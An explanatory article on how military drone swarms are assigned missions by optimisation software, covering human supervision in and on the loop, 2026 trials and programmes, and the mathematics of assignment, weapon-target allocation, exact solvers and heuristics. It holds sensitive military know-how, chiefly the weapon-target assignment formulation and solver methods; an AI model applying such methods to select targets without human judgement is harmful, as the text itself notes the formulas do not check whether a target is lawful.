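# Assigning missions to military drone swarms by optimisation, and what human control of it requires

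## Drone swarms and the step at which missions are assigned

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, in the air, on land or at sea, that coordinate their actions towards a common goal. Armed forces want swarms largely to reduce the number of people each drone needs. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026), a reprint from The Economist. A swarm is meant to let one person or a small team direct many machines.

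The next step is to match drones to missions. A mission is any piece of work to be assigned, such as searching an area, relaying communications or, where authorised, applying force. A commander with three drones and three missions can match them on a notepad. With twenty drones of different range and equipment, thirty missions of unequal importance and changing weather, nobody can compare the options by hand in the time available, so software called an allocator does the matching. Because missions can include the use of force, the matching concerns lawyers and commanders as well as engineers.

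### Swarms and crowds of piloted drones

Experts disagree on how many machines make a swarm. The definition above follows *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The study sets no minimum size, since some experts accept two machines and others require at least forty. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), defines a swarm as at least three platforms working under one command authority towards a shared objective.

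Size is a poor guide to whether a group of drones is a swarm. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show, then a world record, but an external computer commanded them all and the drones made no decisions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that machines that only follow their own pre-planned paths may look collective without collaborating. Four drones that redivide a search area when one of them drops out are better described as a swarm.

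A crowd of individually piloted drones is not a swarm either, because the pilots coordinate the drones in their heads and over their radios. If one aircraft fails, people must agree on who takes over its job. In a swarm, software does some of that work, which also changes what planners have to specify. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from a military aircraft, its planners wanted a flight plan for each drone, but there were none because the drones worked out their paths in flight. The planners had to learn to assign a "box" of airspace instead.

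The harder disagreement is over central control. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe swarms as typically decentralised, and they report the view that a group with a human central controller is arguably not a swarm. In Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich's scheme, a central command node can plan for every unit and the group is still a swarm. The disagreement matters less for assigning missions than it seems, because software does the matching that pilots and their commanders would otherwise talk through, whether the allocator runs on one computer or is spread over all the drones.

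### Command, control and coordination

People often mean different things by "control" of a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish between what orders humans give (command), how the work is distributed within the swarm (control), and how the drones carry it out together (coordination).

An operator may give a swarm a simple order, such as flying to a place and taking pictures, or state a broader intent. In a firefighting example, the human tells the swarm to isolate the danger, secure a perimeter and open a path for rescue vehicles, and leaves the robots to work out what securing a perimeter involves. Other systems offer a fixed library of behaviours from which the operator picks one. In CODE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, the vehicles recommended actions that a supervisor could approve or reject. A commander can also simply limit the area and hours in which the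 swarm may operate. In 2020 swarms could follow only the simpler orders, not one like "take that hill", because programmers had to define every element of an order beforehand. Even the simpler orders worked mostly in tests and simulation.

Control covers how orders are passed on. One drone may receive the command and task all the others, several "squad leaders" may do so for their own groups, or the operator may broadcast to the whole swarm and let each drone respond. Coordination covers how the drones then act on those orders. They may follow a leader, vote or bid for tasks, weigh the costs and rewards of possible actions, or just react to their neighbours, as fish in a shoal do.

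The military meaning of control is somewhat different. In NATO usage, it is a commander's authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, including the responsibility for seeing that orders are carried out. An engineer who says that an algorithm "controls" the swarm is describing a mechanism and does not give the algorithm this authority or responsibility.

UNIDIR's scheme is good for sorting designs but less helpful for locating the allocator, which falls under two of its headings. The scheme puts a central controller that hands out tasks under control and drones that bid for the same tasks under coordination, yet both arrangements produce a list of which drone does which task. It is easier to find the assignment step by tracing an order down from the person who gives it.

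### From a commander's aim to a drone in the air

Most major armed forces distinguish three levels of command. At the strategic level, commanders turn a political aim into military objectives and allocate resources. At the operational level, they turn those objectives into concrete tasks, and at the tactical level, they direct particular units. A swarm operates at the tactical level, even when the decision to deploy it comes from a higher level.

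In a hypothetical example, a river has flooded, and a brigade commander with six drones wants to know by dawn which of two roads trucks can use. She also wants a cut-off village to stay in radio contact.

| Step | What it produces | In the flood example |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A result the commander wants | Find a usable road by dawn; keep the village in contact |
| Mission list | Separate pieces of work, each with a place, a time and requirements | Survey the east road; survey the west road; inspect the bridge; relay radio from above the ridge |
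| **Allocation** | A match between drones and missions | Drones 1 and 2 survey the east road, 3 the west road, 4 inspects the bridge, 5 and 6 share the relay |
| Routes | A path and a timetable for each drone | Drone 5 flies round the north end of the ridge; drone 6 relieves it at two in the morning |
| Execution | Flying, sensing and reporting | Drone 3 sends pictures of the west road under water |

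The allocation, in the middle row, is the step at issue from here on. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich describe it as turning mission objectives into the best available assignment of units, given what each platform can do, what each mission needs and how well the units can communicate. (They also use "task allocation" for the division of labour between the operator and the machine, which is a separate matter.)

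In practice the steps depend on each other. Whether drone 4 is a good choice for the bridge depends on the length of its route, so an allocator needs at least a rough estimate of the routes before it can match drones to tasks. Events during execution can also make it necessary to repeat earlier steps in the table. If drone 5 loses power over the ridge, the village has no relay until a person or software computes a new allocation, which is called replanning.

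The upper rows matter just as much, because they determine what the allocator has to work with. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli stress that military decision-making is a chain in which a choice at one link limits the choices at the next. An analyst who puts forward one item and leaves out another shapes what the commander will see. If nobody had listed the bridge, no allocator would have sent a drone to it. Some systems also generate new missions from what their sensors detect, so software writes part of the list as well as matching drones to it.

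### In the loop and on the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot proceed without that person's decision, and *on the loop* when the system proceeds by itself while the person supervises and can change or stop what it does. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich take this distinction from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which bases it on the person's causal role. The system produces no output without a contribution from the person in the loop, whereas a person on the loop can redirect a process that would otherwise run to its end.

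A small design change can turn a required approval into an option to stop the mission. Suppose the allocator displays its plan for the six flood drones. If they stay on the ground until the commander presses "approve", she is in the loop, even if she approves routinely. If they take off after thirty seconds unless she presses "stop", she is on the loop. The screen may look almost the same, but if she is on the telephone and doesn't respond, the drones stay grounded under the first design and take off under the second. Baum and Laux observe that an influential scale of automation places these two arrangements on neighbouring levels, as though the second only gave the machine a little more authority.

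On-the-loop supervision comes in three forms in the DLR paper, which differ in when the person can act:

- Continuous supervision (the authors call it synchronous): the operator watches the system work and can intervene in real time.
- Supervision after the fact (asynchronous): the operator reviews what the system did, periodically or once an action is complete, and any correction affects only later operations.
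- Supervision by limits set beforehand (anticipatory): the operator lays down constraints before the system begins, and so shapes the range of decisions open to it.

If a planner reviews a batch of allocations in the evening and the drones fly in the morning, Baum and Laux count the review as synchronous with a delay, despite the hours between them, because it can still prevent the flight. Every design choice restricts what a system will later do, so Baum and Laux count prior limits as supervision only if they fit a particular deployment and people can revisit them in light of how the system behaves. The Perdix planners' box of airspace would qualify if the planners could redraw it between flights.

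The question "is there a human in the loop?" can therefore be answered only for a specific decision. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The flood commander could similarly have three roles in one system. She might have to approve the first allocation, watch later replanning with the power to veto it, and set in advance the minimum battery charge at which any drone turns for home.

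None of this shows that the supervision is effective. A commander whose approval is required could still approve forty allocations an hour without reading them. Baum and Laux treat the right causal position as typically necessary but not sufficient, because the person also needs the information, capacity and authority to use it. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich want a person on the loop for mission-critical swarms, ideally in real time, and people in the loop for particular judgements, such as confirming a victim's exact position on a camera feed during a rescue.

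### One allocator, two roles

The allocator represents each mission as an entry in a list, with a place, a time, some requirements and a number for its importance. It uses the same calculation to match drones to a radio relay mission as to an attack. The same program can therefore have very different roles in two operations, or in two missions of the same operation.

When the allocator proposes that drone 4 inspect the bridge and an officer accepts or changes the proposal, the allocator is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends a course of action but does not itself apply force. If drone 4 sets off without an officer's approval, the system is more autonomous, but the mission still involves no force. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention (legal definitions vary). An allocator becomes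 part of such a system when its missions involve force, its output goes straight to armed drones, and no person has chosen the targets.

A common arrangement falls between these and is harder to classify. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a swarm in which a human operator chooses the target and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the swarm then chooses which of its units will act, using criteria such as distance and payload. This may often be a modest delegation, but the software's choice of drone also affects when it arrives, and the facts behind the operator's decision may have changed by then.

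Whether the allocator chooses targets depends largely on how specific the entries in the mission list are. If an entry names one object that a person has identified, the allocator only pairs that object with a drone. If it describes a class of objects anywhere in an area, the machines must find the instances themselves, and matching drones to whatever they find amounts to choosing targets. The allocator's code could be identical in both cases, so a product label such as "decision support" is weak evidence about any particular use. Judging that use requires knowing who wrote the mission list and what happens to the plan once it is complete.

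### Trials and use in 2026

In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote that no military swarm was operational. According to The Straits Times, Israel used the first combat drone swarm in Gaza the following year, though how its drones communicated is unclear. By 2026 there are trials, a large American competition and small-scale use in war. Most public evidence about all three comes from the organisations that run or sell the systems.

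The best-documented trial is British. In *Dstl drone swarm accelerates Army autonomy ambition* (2026), Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory, reports that the British Army has completed eight weeks of experiments with a test bed of eight uncrewed aircraft. Two industry teams, one led by the Saab company BlueBear and the other by Applied Intuition, had earlier demonstrated competing versions on representative battlefield tasks. Dstl mentions reconnaissance and surveillance as uses. According to Forces News (2026), the armed forces minister Al Carns told Parliament that this first phase ended in April 2026. Janes (2021) described an earlier and larger British demonstration, in which three operators managed twenty drones over two weeks and more than 220 sorties. The progress since then is that soldiers now fly the test bed in their own experiments. Dstl quotes a brigadier who speaks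 of "true swarms", groups of robots that people command as groups. It does not say who chose the missions in the trial, or how much of the matching the software did.

Other British work concerns the parts a larger swarm would need. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) reports that British, American and Australian swarms shared data with one another at an exercise called AWE26. Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* (2026) describes an image-recognition system as a building block for swarming. The system is now going to three army units.

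The American effort addresses the assignment step more directly. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, opened a competition worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. DIU (2026) describes it as a technology layer that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then directed the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wanted people to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. Any allocator needs roughly those four items as input, and the difficulty is converting plain language into numbers the allocator can use without losing the speaker's meaning.

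In the Pentagon's account, the operator chooses what is to be done, and Donovan calls the human "the ethical decision maker". The software would still have a large role. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), it would have to turn a spoken order into a detailed plan for several kinds of vehicle and adapt the plan to new information without asking for instructions. The guidance to companies allows for links failing at times and requires displays that show accurately when the operator can reach the vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator who has lost the link is no longer continuously on the loop and can rely only on limits set beforehand.

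On 19 November 2026 the department announced that the programme had advanced, as reported in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Evaluators have tested the entries live, with criteria that include whether they reduce the operator's workload, and the department plans to publish results when the competition ends, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* (2026). Until then, the only support for the claim that one person can direct a mixed fleet this way is the sponsor's own statement.

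A separate American experiment shows how hard it can be to establish whether a person or a machine chose the targets. On 8 January 2026 the Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme flew four drones, one leading the other three, against simulated targets. The narrator of the official video said that the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, which supplied the coordinating software, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. The narrator may have been describing a future system and Auterion the actual test, but Auterion also has a commercial interest in how its software is described.

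Several suppliers have systems in small-scale use in Ukraine, and The Straits Times gives some detail on how the work is divided between operators and drones. With Pasika, made by Sine Engineering, drones navigate on their own to a preset area and wait there for an instruction to strike targets that the operator has identified. Swarmer's system reportedly had its first success in September 2025, when an operator controlling three drones used one to find the target and the other two then engaged it automatically. The company says it has since tested groups of up to 25. Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, claims that his software automatically reassigns a target when a drone is lost, which is replanning in the sense used above, but the article says only that this "may already be in use" in Ukraine. In all three accounts a person picks the target, but the accounts rely heavily on the makers' statements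 and there is little independent confirmation.

Reports of mass attacks are even weaker evidence, because several hundred drones flying at once are no more proof of coordination than the Olympic light show was. Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on 13 March 2026, and the article suggests that swarms may have played a role.

Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, is sceptical of the word "swarm". In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary that gives his own view and not the institute's, he argues that "single operator, multi-platform" best describes current technology, and that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. This fits the small numbers above and some Ukrainian analysts' estimate that mature swarms of tens of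 drones are two or three years away, largely because the radio networks between drones are hard to enlarge. Tollast expects most of the near-term gains to come from the simpler arrangement, including shorter planning times when one operator directs tens of aircraft through a planning application.

His phrase refers to the number of operators and platforms but doesn't specify who assigns jobs to the drones. One person might assign a job to each of five drones by hand, or list five jobs and let software assign them. With Swarmer's three drones, there was hardly anything to allocate. With tens of aircraft and more jobs than aircraft, the operator depends on the software's choice and the formula used to make it.

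## The assignment problem as mathematics

The assignment problem uses a table with one row for each drone and one column for each mission. Each cell holds a score, an estimate of what the plan gains if that drone takes that mission. The allocator has to pick the cells with the highest total score, without giving any drone two missions or any mission two drones.

To write this down, number the drones i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the missions j in the same way. The variable $x_{ij}$ is 1 if drone i gets mission j and 0 if it does not, so a complete plan is a grid of ones and zeros. Let $w_j$ be the weight of mission j, a number for how much it counts against the others, and let $p_{ij}$ be the estimated chance that drone i completes it. The allocator looks for the plan that maximises

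$$\sum_i \sum_j w_j \, p_{ij} \, x_{ij}$$

subject to

$$\sum_i x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every mission } j, \qquad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every drone } i.$$

The first line is the objective function, the formula that gives each possible plan a score. Pairs outside the plan have an x of 0, so they add nothing to the score. The second line contains two hard constraints, which every plan must meet whatever its score. Each mission gets exactly one drone, and each drone gets exactly one mission.

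Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, showed that the simplest case of assigning tasks in a robot team is a problem operations researchers already knew from matching workers to jobs. They score each pairing of robot and task by subtracting the expected cost, such as battery power, from the expected quality of the result, which is more general than multiplying importance by chance of success. A robot that reaches quality 20 at a cost of 10 therefore scores the same as one that reaches quality 15 at a cost of 5. Any estimation method will do if it yields one number per pair, but they warn that leaving out a relevant factor can have detrimental or even catastrophic effects.

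Other versions change the objective. The survey *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts a cost in each cell and minimises the sum. *Task Allocation of UAVs for Monitoring Missions via Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Chakraa, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) plans inspections of industrial sites. For a routine patrol, it minimises the drones' total energy use. After an accident, it minimises the longest time any drone takes, so that the information is complete as early as possible.

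The "exactly one" rules work only if there are as many drones as missions. With more missions than drones, planners relax the rule for missions to "at most one", so the optimisation also determines which missions go unflown. A score of zero does not forbid a pairing. A drone without a radio scores zero on a relay mission but could still be assigned to it, because every mission must get a drone. To exclude the pairing, the planner has to fix its $x_{ij}$ at 0.

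### Three drones and three missions

Suppose a commander has three drones and three missions: searching for a patrol missing in the hills (weight 10), relaying communications (weight 6) and surveying a road (weight 4). How she chooses the weights is a separate problem. Each cell below gives the drone's chance of success and then its score, which is that chance times the mission's weight.

| Drone | Search (10) | Relay (6) | Survey (4) |
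|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 → 9.0 | 0.8 → 4.8 | 0.7 → 2.8 |
| B | 0.8 → 8.0 | 0.4 → 2.4 | 0.6 → 2.4 |
| C | 0.5 → 5.0 | 0.5 → 3.0 | 0.9 → 3.6 |

Any of three drones can search, either of the other two can take the relay, and the last one surveys the road. That makes six plans:

| Search | Relay | Survey | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | C | 8.0 + 4.8 + 3.6 = 16.4 |
| A | B | C | 9.0 + 2.4 + 3.6 = 15.0 |
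| A | C | B | 9.0 + 3.0 + 2.4 = 14.4 |
| B | C | A | 8.0 + 3.0 + 2.8 = 13.8 |
| C | A | B | 5.0 + 4.8 + 2.4 = 12.2 |
| C | B | A | 5.0 + 2.4 + 2.8 = 10.2 |

Someone matching by hand would probably start with the highest score in the table, which assigns A to search. The highest score still available is then C's 3.6 for the survey, and B gets the relay because nothing else is left. Computer scientists call this a greedy method, and here it scores 15.0.

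The best plan, which scores 16.4, sends the second-best drone to the most important mission. Moving A from the search to the relay and putting B in its place lowers the search score by only 1.0, because B is nearly as good at searching, but raises the relay score by 2.4, because B is a poor relay. The best plan therefore depends on how each drone compares with the one that would replace it, and may not give a drone the mission it does best.

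A commander might still object to the best plan, because it gives a 0.8 chance of finding the patrol instead of a possible 0.9, in exchange for a more reliable radio link. If she thinks no radio link is worth that reduction, the arithmetic is still right, but the weights do not match her priorities.

### Why large tables are still easy

The number of possible plans grows very fast as drones and missions are added. Ten drones and ten missions allow about 3.6 million plans, and twenty of each allow about 2.4 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would take about 77 years to check all the plans for twenty drones and twenty missions.

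The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best plan without checking every possible one. The number of steps grows with the number of drones times the square of the number of missions, so doubling both makes the calculation take about eight times as long. When Gerkey and Matarić ran it in 2004 on an ordinary processor of the time, it solved problems with tens of robots in under a millisecond and one with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second.

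The method can skip nearly all the plans because a short proof can rule them out together. In the example, give drone A the number 4.8, B 3.0 and C 3.6. Give the search 5.0 and the other two missions 0. In each of the nine cells, the drone's number plus the mission's number is at least as large as the score. Since every plan uses each drone once and each mission once, no plan can score more than all six numbers together, which is 16.4. One plan reaches 16.4, so it must be the best. The Hungarian method adjusts numbers of this kind until a plan meets the limit they set, and for the one-to-one problem it always gets there. (Auctions among drones can find the same numbers as prices.)

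### Teams, schedules and simultaneous missions

Few real operations assign just one drone to each mission and one mission to each drone. Gerkey and Matarić classify the more complex cases using three questions, and later work uses their abbreviations.

- Can a robot carry out several tasks at the same moment (MT) or only one (ST)?
- Do some tasks need several robots (MR), or does every task need exactly one (SR)?
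- Does the planner assign only what is to be done now (IA), or build a schedule over time (TA)?

In this scheme, a multi-task robot does several tasks at once, as a drone does when it relays radio traffic while filming the road below. A drone that surveys one road and then another does not qualify, because doing jobs in turn is a matter of scheduling. In 2004 Gerkey and Matarić thought multi-task robots were uncommon, since most mobile robots could do little to their surroundings except move through them, though they noted that sensing and computing tasks fit the description well.

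| Case | Example | Textbook problem it matches |
|---|---|---|
| One drone per mission, assigned once (ST-SR-IA) | Drones A, B and C above | Optimal assignment |
| One drone per mission, with a schedule (ST-SR-TA) | Three drones survey nine roads in turn | Scheduling jobs on parallel machines |
| Missions for several drones, assigned once (ST-MR-IA) | Two drones together locate a radio beacon | Set partitioning |
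| Missions for several drones, with a schedule (ST-MR-TA) | Drones deliver parcels, some of which need two carriers | Scheduling jobs that occupy several machines at once |
| Drones with simultaneous missions, and missions for several drones (MT-MR-IA) | Patrolling drones divide up which kinds of event to watch for | Set covering |

The three questions give eight combinations. Only the first row of the table has a known method that is both exact and always fast.

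Assigning missions to teams is difficult because a group's score is not the sum of its members' scores. If a mission needs a thermal camera, a group without one scores zero, however many drones it contains. The planner may need a separate score for every possible group, and ten drones can form 1,023 groups, while twenty can form more than a million. Scheduling also increases the number of possible plans. There are 20,160 ways to divide six missions among three drones and choose the order in which each drone flies its share, and over 43 billion ways to do the same with twelve missions.

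Tasks often depend on each other, but even this taxonomy assumes that they don't, as its authors admit. A drone's score for surveying a bridge depends on whether it has just come from the next valley, and once journeys count, the problem contains the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of places. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* extends the scheme to linked scores and constraints. According to Sims (2022), it sorts problems into those with no dependencies, dependencies within one robot's schedule, dependencies across several robots' schedules, and complex dependencies.

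The value of giving a job to one robot can depend on the other robots' schedules. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2025) gives an example from disaster relief, in which some robots search and others clear debris that may block the searchers' way. A clearing job near a search site is worth more than the same job far away, because the clearing robot will be nearby if a searcher gets stuck. Only one clearing robot will have to help, so the extra value shrinks if another is already nearby. A fixed table of scores cannot express this, because each job's score depends on the rest of the plan.

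### The weapon-target assignment problem

The oldest military form of the problem dates from the 1950s. In the weapon-target assignment problem, a planner has several types of weapon and a limited number of each, and a list of targets with a value $V_j$ for each. Several weapons may go to one target, and some targets may get none. In the taxonomy's terms, each unit does one task, a task can take several units, and the planner assigns them once. The textbook version minimises the total value expected to survive:

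$$\min \sum_j V_j \prod_i (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the number of units of type i sent to target j, a whole number, and $p_{ij}$ is the chance that one such unit succeeds. The number of units of each type sent out cannot exceed the number available. A target survives only if every unit sent to it fails, so the formula multiplies the chances of failure, which assumes that the failures are independent. The list of targets and their values are inputs, and the formula does not check whether an object on the list is a lawful target.

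The same formula describes a search for a lost person. Areas replace targets, the probability that the person is in an area replaces the target's value, and dogs, walkers and aircraft replace weapons. A search also shows why added units bring diminishing returns. Suppose a missing patrol is in the northern valley with probability 0.6 and in the southern one with probability 0.4, and each drone has an even chance of seeing the patrol if it searches the right valley. The first drone sent north adds 0.30 to the chance of success. A second adds only 0.15 there, because it helps only if the patrol is in that valley and the first drone has missed it. The second drone should go south, where it adds 0.20.

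If all drones are identical, the planner can keep placing each one where it adds most, and the result is the best plan. If the drones differ, this can fail for the same reason the greedy method failed in the three-drone example. The Hungarian method does not help either, because it needs one fixed score per pair, and here a drone's contribution depends on which other drones go to the same place.

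The best division also changes with the size of the swarm. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) studies tasks whose results improve at different rates as robots join. It finds that the hardest tasks should get more than their share of robots only when the swarm is large and has robots to spare. The researchers had expected this to hold for every swarm. A planner therefore cannot get a good plan for twenty drones by doubling every number in a good plan for ten, and the allocator has to compute a new one.

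### What makes a problem hard

Computer scientists call the weapon-target problem, and every case in the taxonomy except the simplest, NP-hard. If twenty different drones may each search any of twenty areas, there are about 10²⁶ plans, far too many to check one by one. But the number of plans alone does not explain why these problems are hard, because the one-to-one problem also has an enormous number of plans and a computer solves it in a moment.

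No known method always finds the best plan for an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If each extra mission doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more missions in the same time. With the Hungarian method, the same computer could handle about ten times as many drones and missions.

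NP-hardness describes the worst case. Nobody can guarantee that every instance of the problem will be solved quickly, but the one a commander faces tomorrow may still be quick to solve.

### Exact solvers

Given enough time, an exact method finds the best plan and proves that it is the best, but it is not guaranteed to finish by a set deadline.

Most exact solvers use branch and bound, which discards groups of plans that cannot include the best one. In the three-drone example, a solver might begin with the greedy plan, worth 15.0, and then divide all plans according to which drone searches. If C searches, the plan gets 5.0 for the search and at most 4.8 for the relay and 2.8 for the survey. The total of 12.6 is below 15.0, so the solver drops both plans in which C searches without calculating the value of either. If B searches, the limit is 8.0 + 4.8 + 3.6 = 16.4. A is the better remaining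 drone for the relay and C for the survey, so this limit is the value of an actual plan. If A searches, the limit is 15.6, which is below 16.4, so the solver can stop. A solver that runs out of time can still report the best plan it has found and the most by which any other plan could beat it.

Solvers can now handle much larger weapon-target problems than they could in 2007, when *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported that no existing exact method could solve even a case with 20 weapons and 20 targets. The paper's own methods solved 80-by-80 cases exactly and came very close to the optimum for 200-by-200 cases within a few seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, report a solver that scales to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop, and exact solutions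 in seconds for problems that used to take hours. Their method starts with a small set of partial plans and adds another only if a "pricing" step shows that it could improve the total. It also adds constraints, called cuts, to exclude answers that split a weapon between targets.

Adding timetables and teams sharply reduces the size of the problems that can be solved. In *Distributed Task Assignment in a Swarm of UAVs*, Bobbio, Fliege and Martinez-Sykora model drones that must meet in teams, fly from task to task, and wait for each task's earliest starting time. Their objective function penalises lateness, multiplied by the task's priority. They used a commercial solver to find the best plan for 1,000 cases with 10 drones and 15 tasks, each with random task lengths and starting times. More than 60 per cent of the runs took under 3 seconds, and the median was 2.12 seconds. A few took between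 40 and 220 seconds, although the number of drones, tasks and teams was the same.

An operator used to answers within seconds could thus have to wait more than three minutes. In further tests, with 8 to 29 drones and 5 to 38 tasks, solving times rose steeply once the number of tasks passed a critical point. Allowing about twelve more minutes for a 23-task mission made the problem much easier to solve, so a tight mission deadline can slow planning.

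The best plan may still be a poor one. In one worked case, the solver's plan finished only 7 of the 15 tasks on time. No plan could have finished the other eight on time, because in the published data each task's earliest start plus its duration runs past the deadline. The solver returned a plan anyway because lateness was only a penalty. If the deadline had been a hard constraint, the solver would have reported that no plan existed, and someone would have had to look at the data.

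Routing problems are at least as demanding. The exact method of *Cooperative Routing for an Air-Ground Vehicle Team* (2018) needed around 1,000 seconds for cases with up to 40 places to visit, and 5,000 to 10,000 seconds for 50 places. *An Exact Branch-Price-and-Cut Algorithm for the Vehicle Routing Problem with Floating Targets* (2026) deals with targets that can move while they wait for a vehicle. On twelve benchmark cases, its method was about five times as fast, on average, as an earlier exact method. The two hardest cases still took 39 minutes, down from about six and a half hours, and 26 minutes, down from 83. Those times may be acceptable for planning the evening before an operation, but they are far too long for replanning when a drone has just failed.

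So the number of drones is a poor guide to how hard an allocation is. A planner may be able to handle ten thousand units if it only has to pair them with targets, but may have difficulty with fifteen tasks if teams have to meet at set times.

### Heuristics

A heuristic gives up the proof of optimality in exchange for speed, though some heuristics have a weaker guarantee. On the one-to-one problem, the greedy method always scores at least half the optimum, but it can score barely more than half. Suppose drone A scores 10 on one mission and 9.9 on another, and drone B scores 9.9 on the first and nothing on the second. The greedy method gives A the first mission and B the second, for a total of 10, while the best plan scores 19.8.

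Such cases may be rare. Gerkey and Matarić mention anecdotal evidence that the greedy method does extremely well on typical robot problems, though they had no analysis to support it. They don't think it is worth using for small teams, since the Hungarian method finds the optimum in under a millisecond. If missions arrive one at a time and the planner may not reassign a busy drone, the greedy method's guarantee falls to a third of what perfect foresight would have achieved, and no other method can guarantee more. For auctions, Rossano and colleagues point out that the guarantee of half holds only when added tasks bring diminishing gains, which is not the case for their clearing robots.

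Other heuristics do not guarantee how good their plans will be. A genetic algorithm starts with random plans, then over many rounds keeps the better ones, combines parts of them and makes random changes. Chakraa and colleagues wrote their inspection problem as an exact model but solved it with a genetic algorithm, followed by a local search that tries to shorten each drone's route. They accept that genetic algorithms may miss the optimum. In flights with real drones, the costs their model predicted closely matched battery use and flight time. This supports the numbers they put into the model, but it does not show how far their plans were from the best. Nguyen and colleagues describe many more methods of this sort, including particle swarms, in which candidate plans move towards the best ones found so far, and deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error how to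 allocate tasks.

A method's exactness may matter less than what its model includes. *Very Large-scale Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Challenging Environments via Robot Redistribution* (2025) tested three methods in a simulated warehouse, with more than 100 robots starting well away from their tasks. The greedy method and the Hungarian method never succeeded. A method that first moved robots from crowded parts of the warehouse to parts with too few succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time. The Hungarian method finds the optimal set of pairings for the values it is given, but those values do not account for robots blocking each other's way.

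## Turning a commander's priorities into numbers

In the three-drone example, the search had a weight of 10, the relay 6 and the survey 4. Few commanders think in such numbers. A commander is more likely to say that finding the patrol comes first, that she also wants a radio link, and that the road survey can wait if necessary. Someone has to turn these priorities into a form the allocator can use. There are several ways to do this, and they can assign different drones to the same mission.

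### Combining several aims

In a weighted sum, as in that example, the weights set how much of one goal the commander will trade for another. With weights of 10 for the search and 6 for the relay, the commander accepts losing six percentage points of the chance of finding the patrol in return for ten points of radio reliability. Whoever sets the weights must accept every such trade, including those that have not come up yet.

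Under a strict priority order, the allocator first picks out the plans with the best chance of finding the patrol and uses the other aims only to choose among those. Drone A must then search, because its chance of 0.9 is the highest. If the relay and the survey keep their original weights, B takes the relay and C the survey, the plan worth 15.0. If the commander also ranks the relay strictly above the survey, C takes the relay, because its chance of 0.5 is higher than B's 0.4, and the plan is worth 14.4 at the original weights. Ranking is easy for the commander, but she has to accept that no gain in a lower-ranked aim can justify even a tiny loss in a higher one. If A's chance of finding the patrol were 0.801 against B's 0.8, A would still search and the radio link would still suffer.

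Alternatively, the planner sets minimum levels for some aims and maximises another. If the relay must have at least a 0.7 chance of success, only A can fly it, so B searches and the result is the 16.4 plan. If the minimum is 0.5, A can search while C relays. The commander has to know what minimum is enough, but she can state it in units she understands. She may also set minimums that no plan can meet together. For example, only A can reach 0.85 on the search or 0.7 on the relay, and A can't do both, so she would have to lower one of them.

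She can also put off the choice until she has seen the options. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The plans that no other plan dominates form the Pareto set, and in the example there are three:

| Search, relay, survey | Finds the patrol | Keeps the radio link | Surveys the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
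| A, C, B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first plan dominates the three that are missing, so the software can discard them without any information about the commander's preferences. She can then choose without weights, but she needs time and must understand what the columns mean. *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (2025), a paper on adapting screen layouts to users, warns that people often find such values hard to interpret. Chances of success are probably easier to interpret than most.

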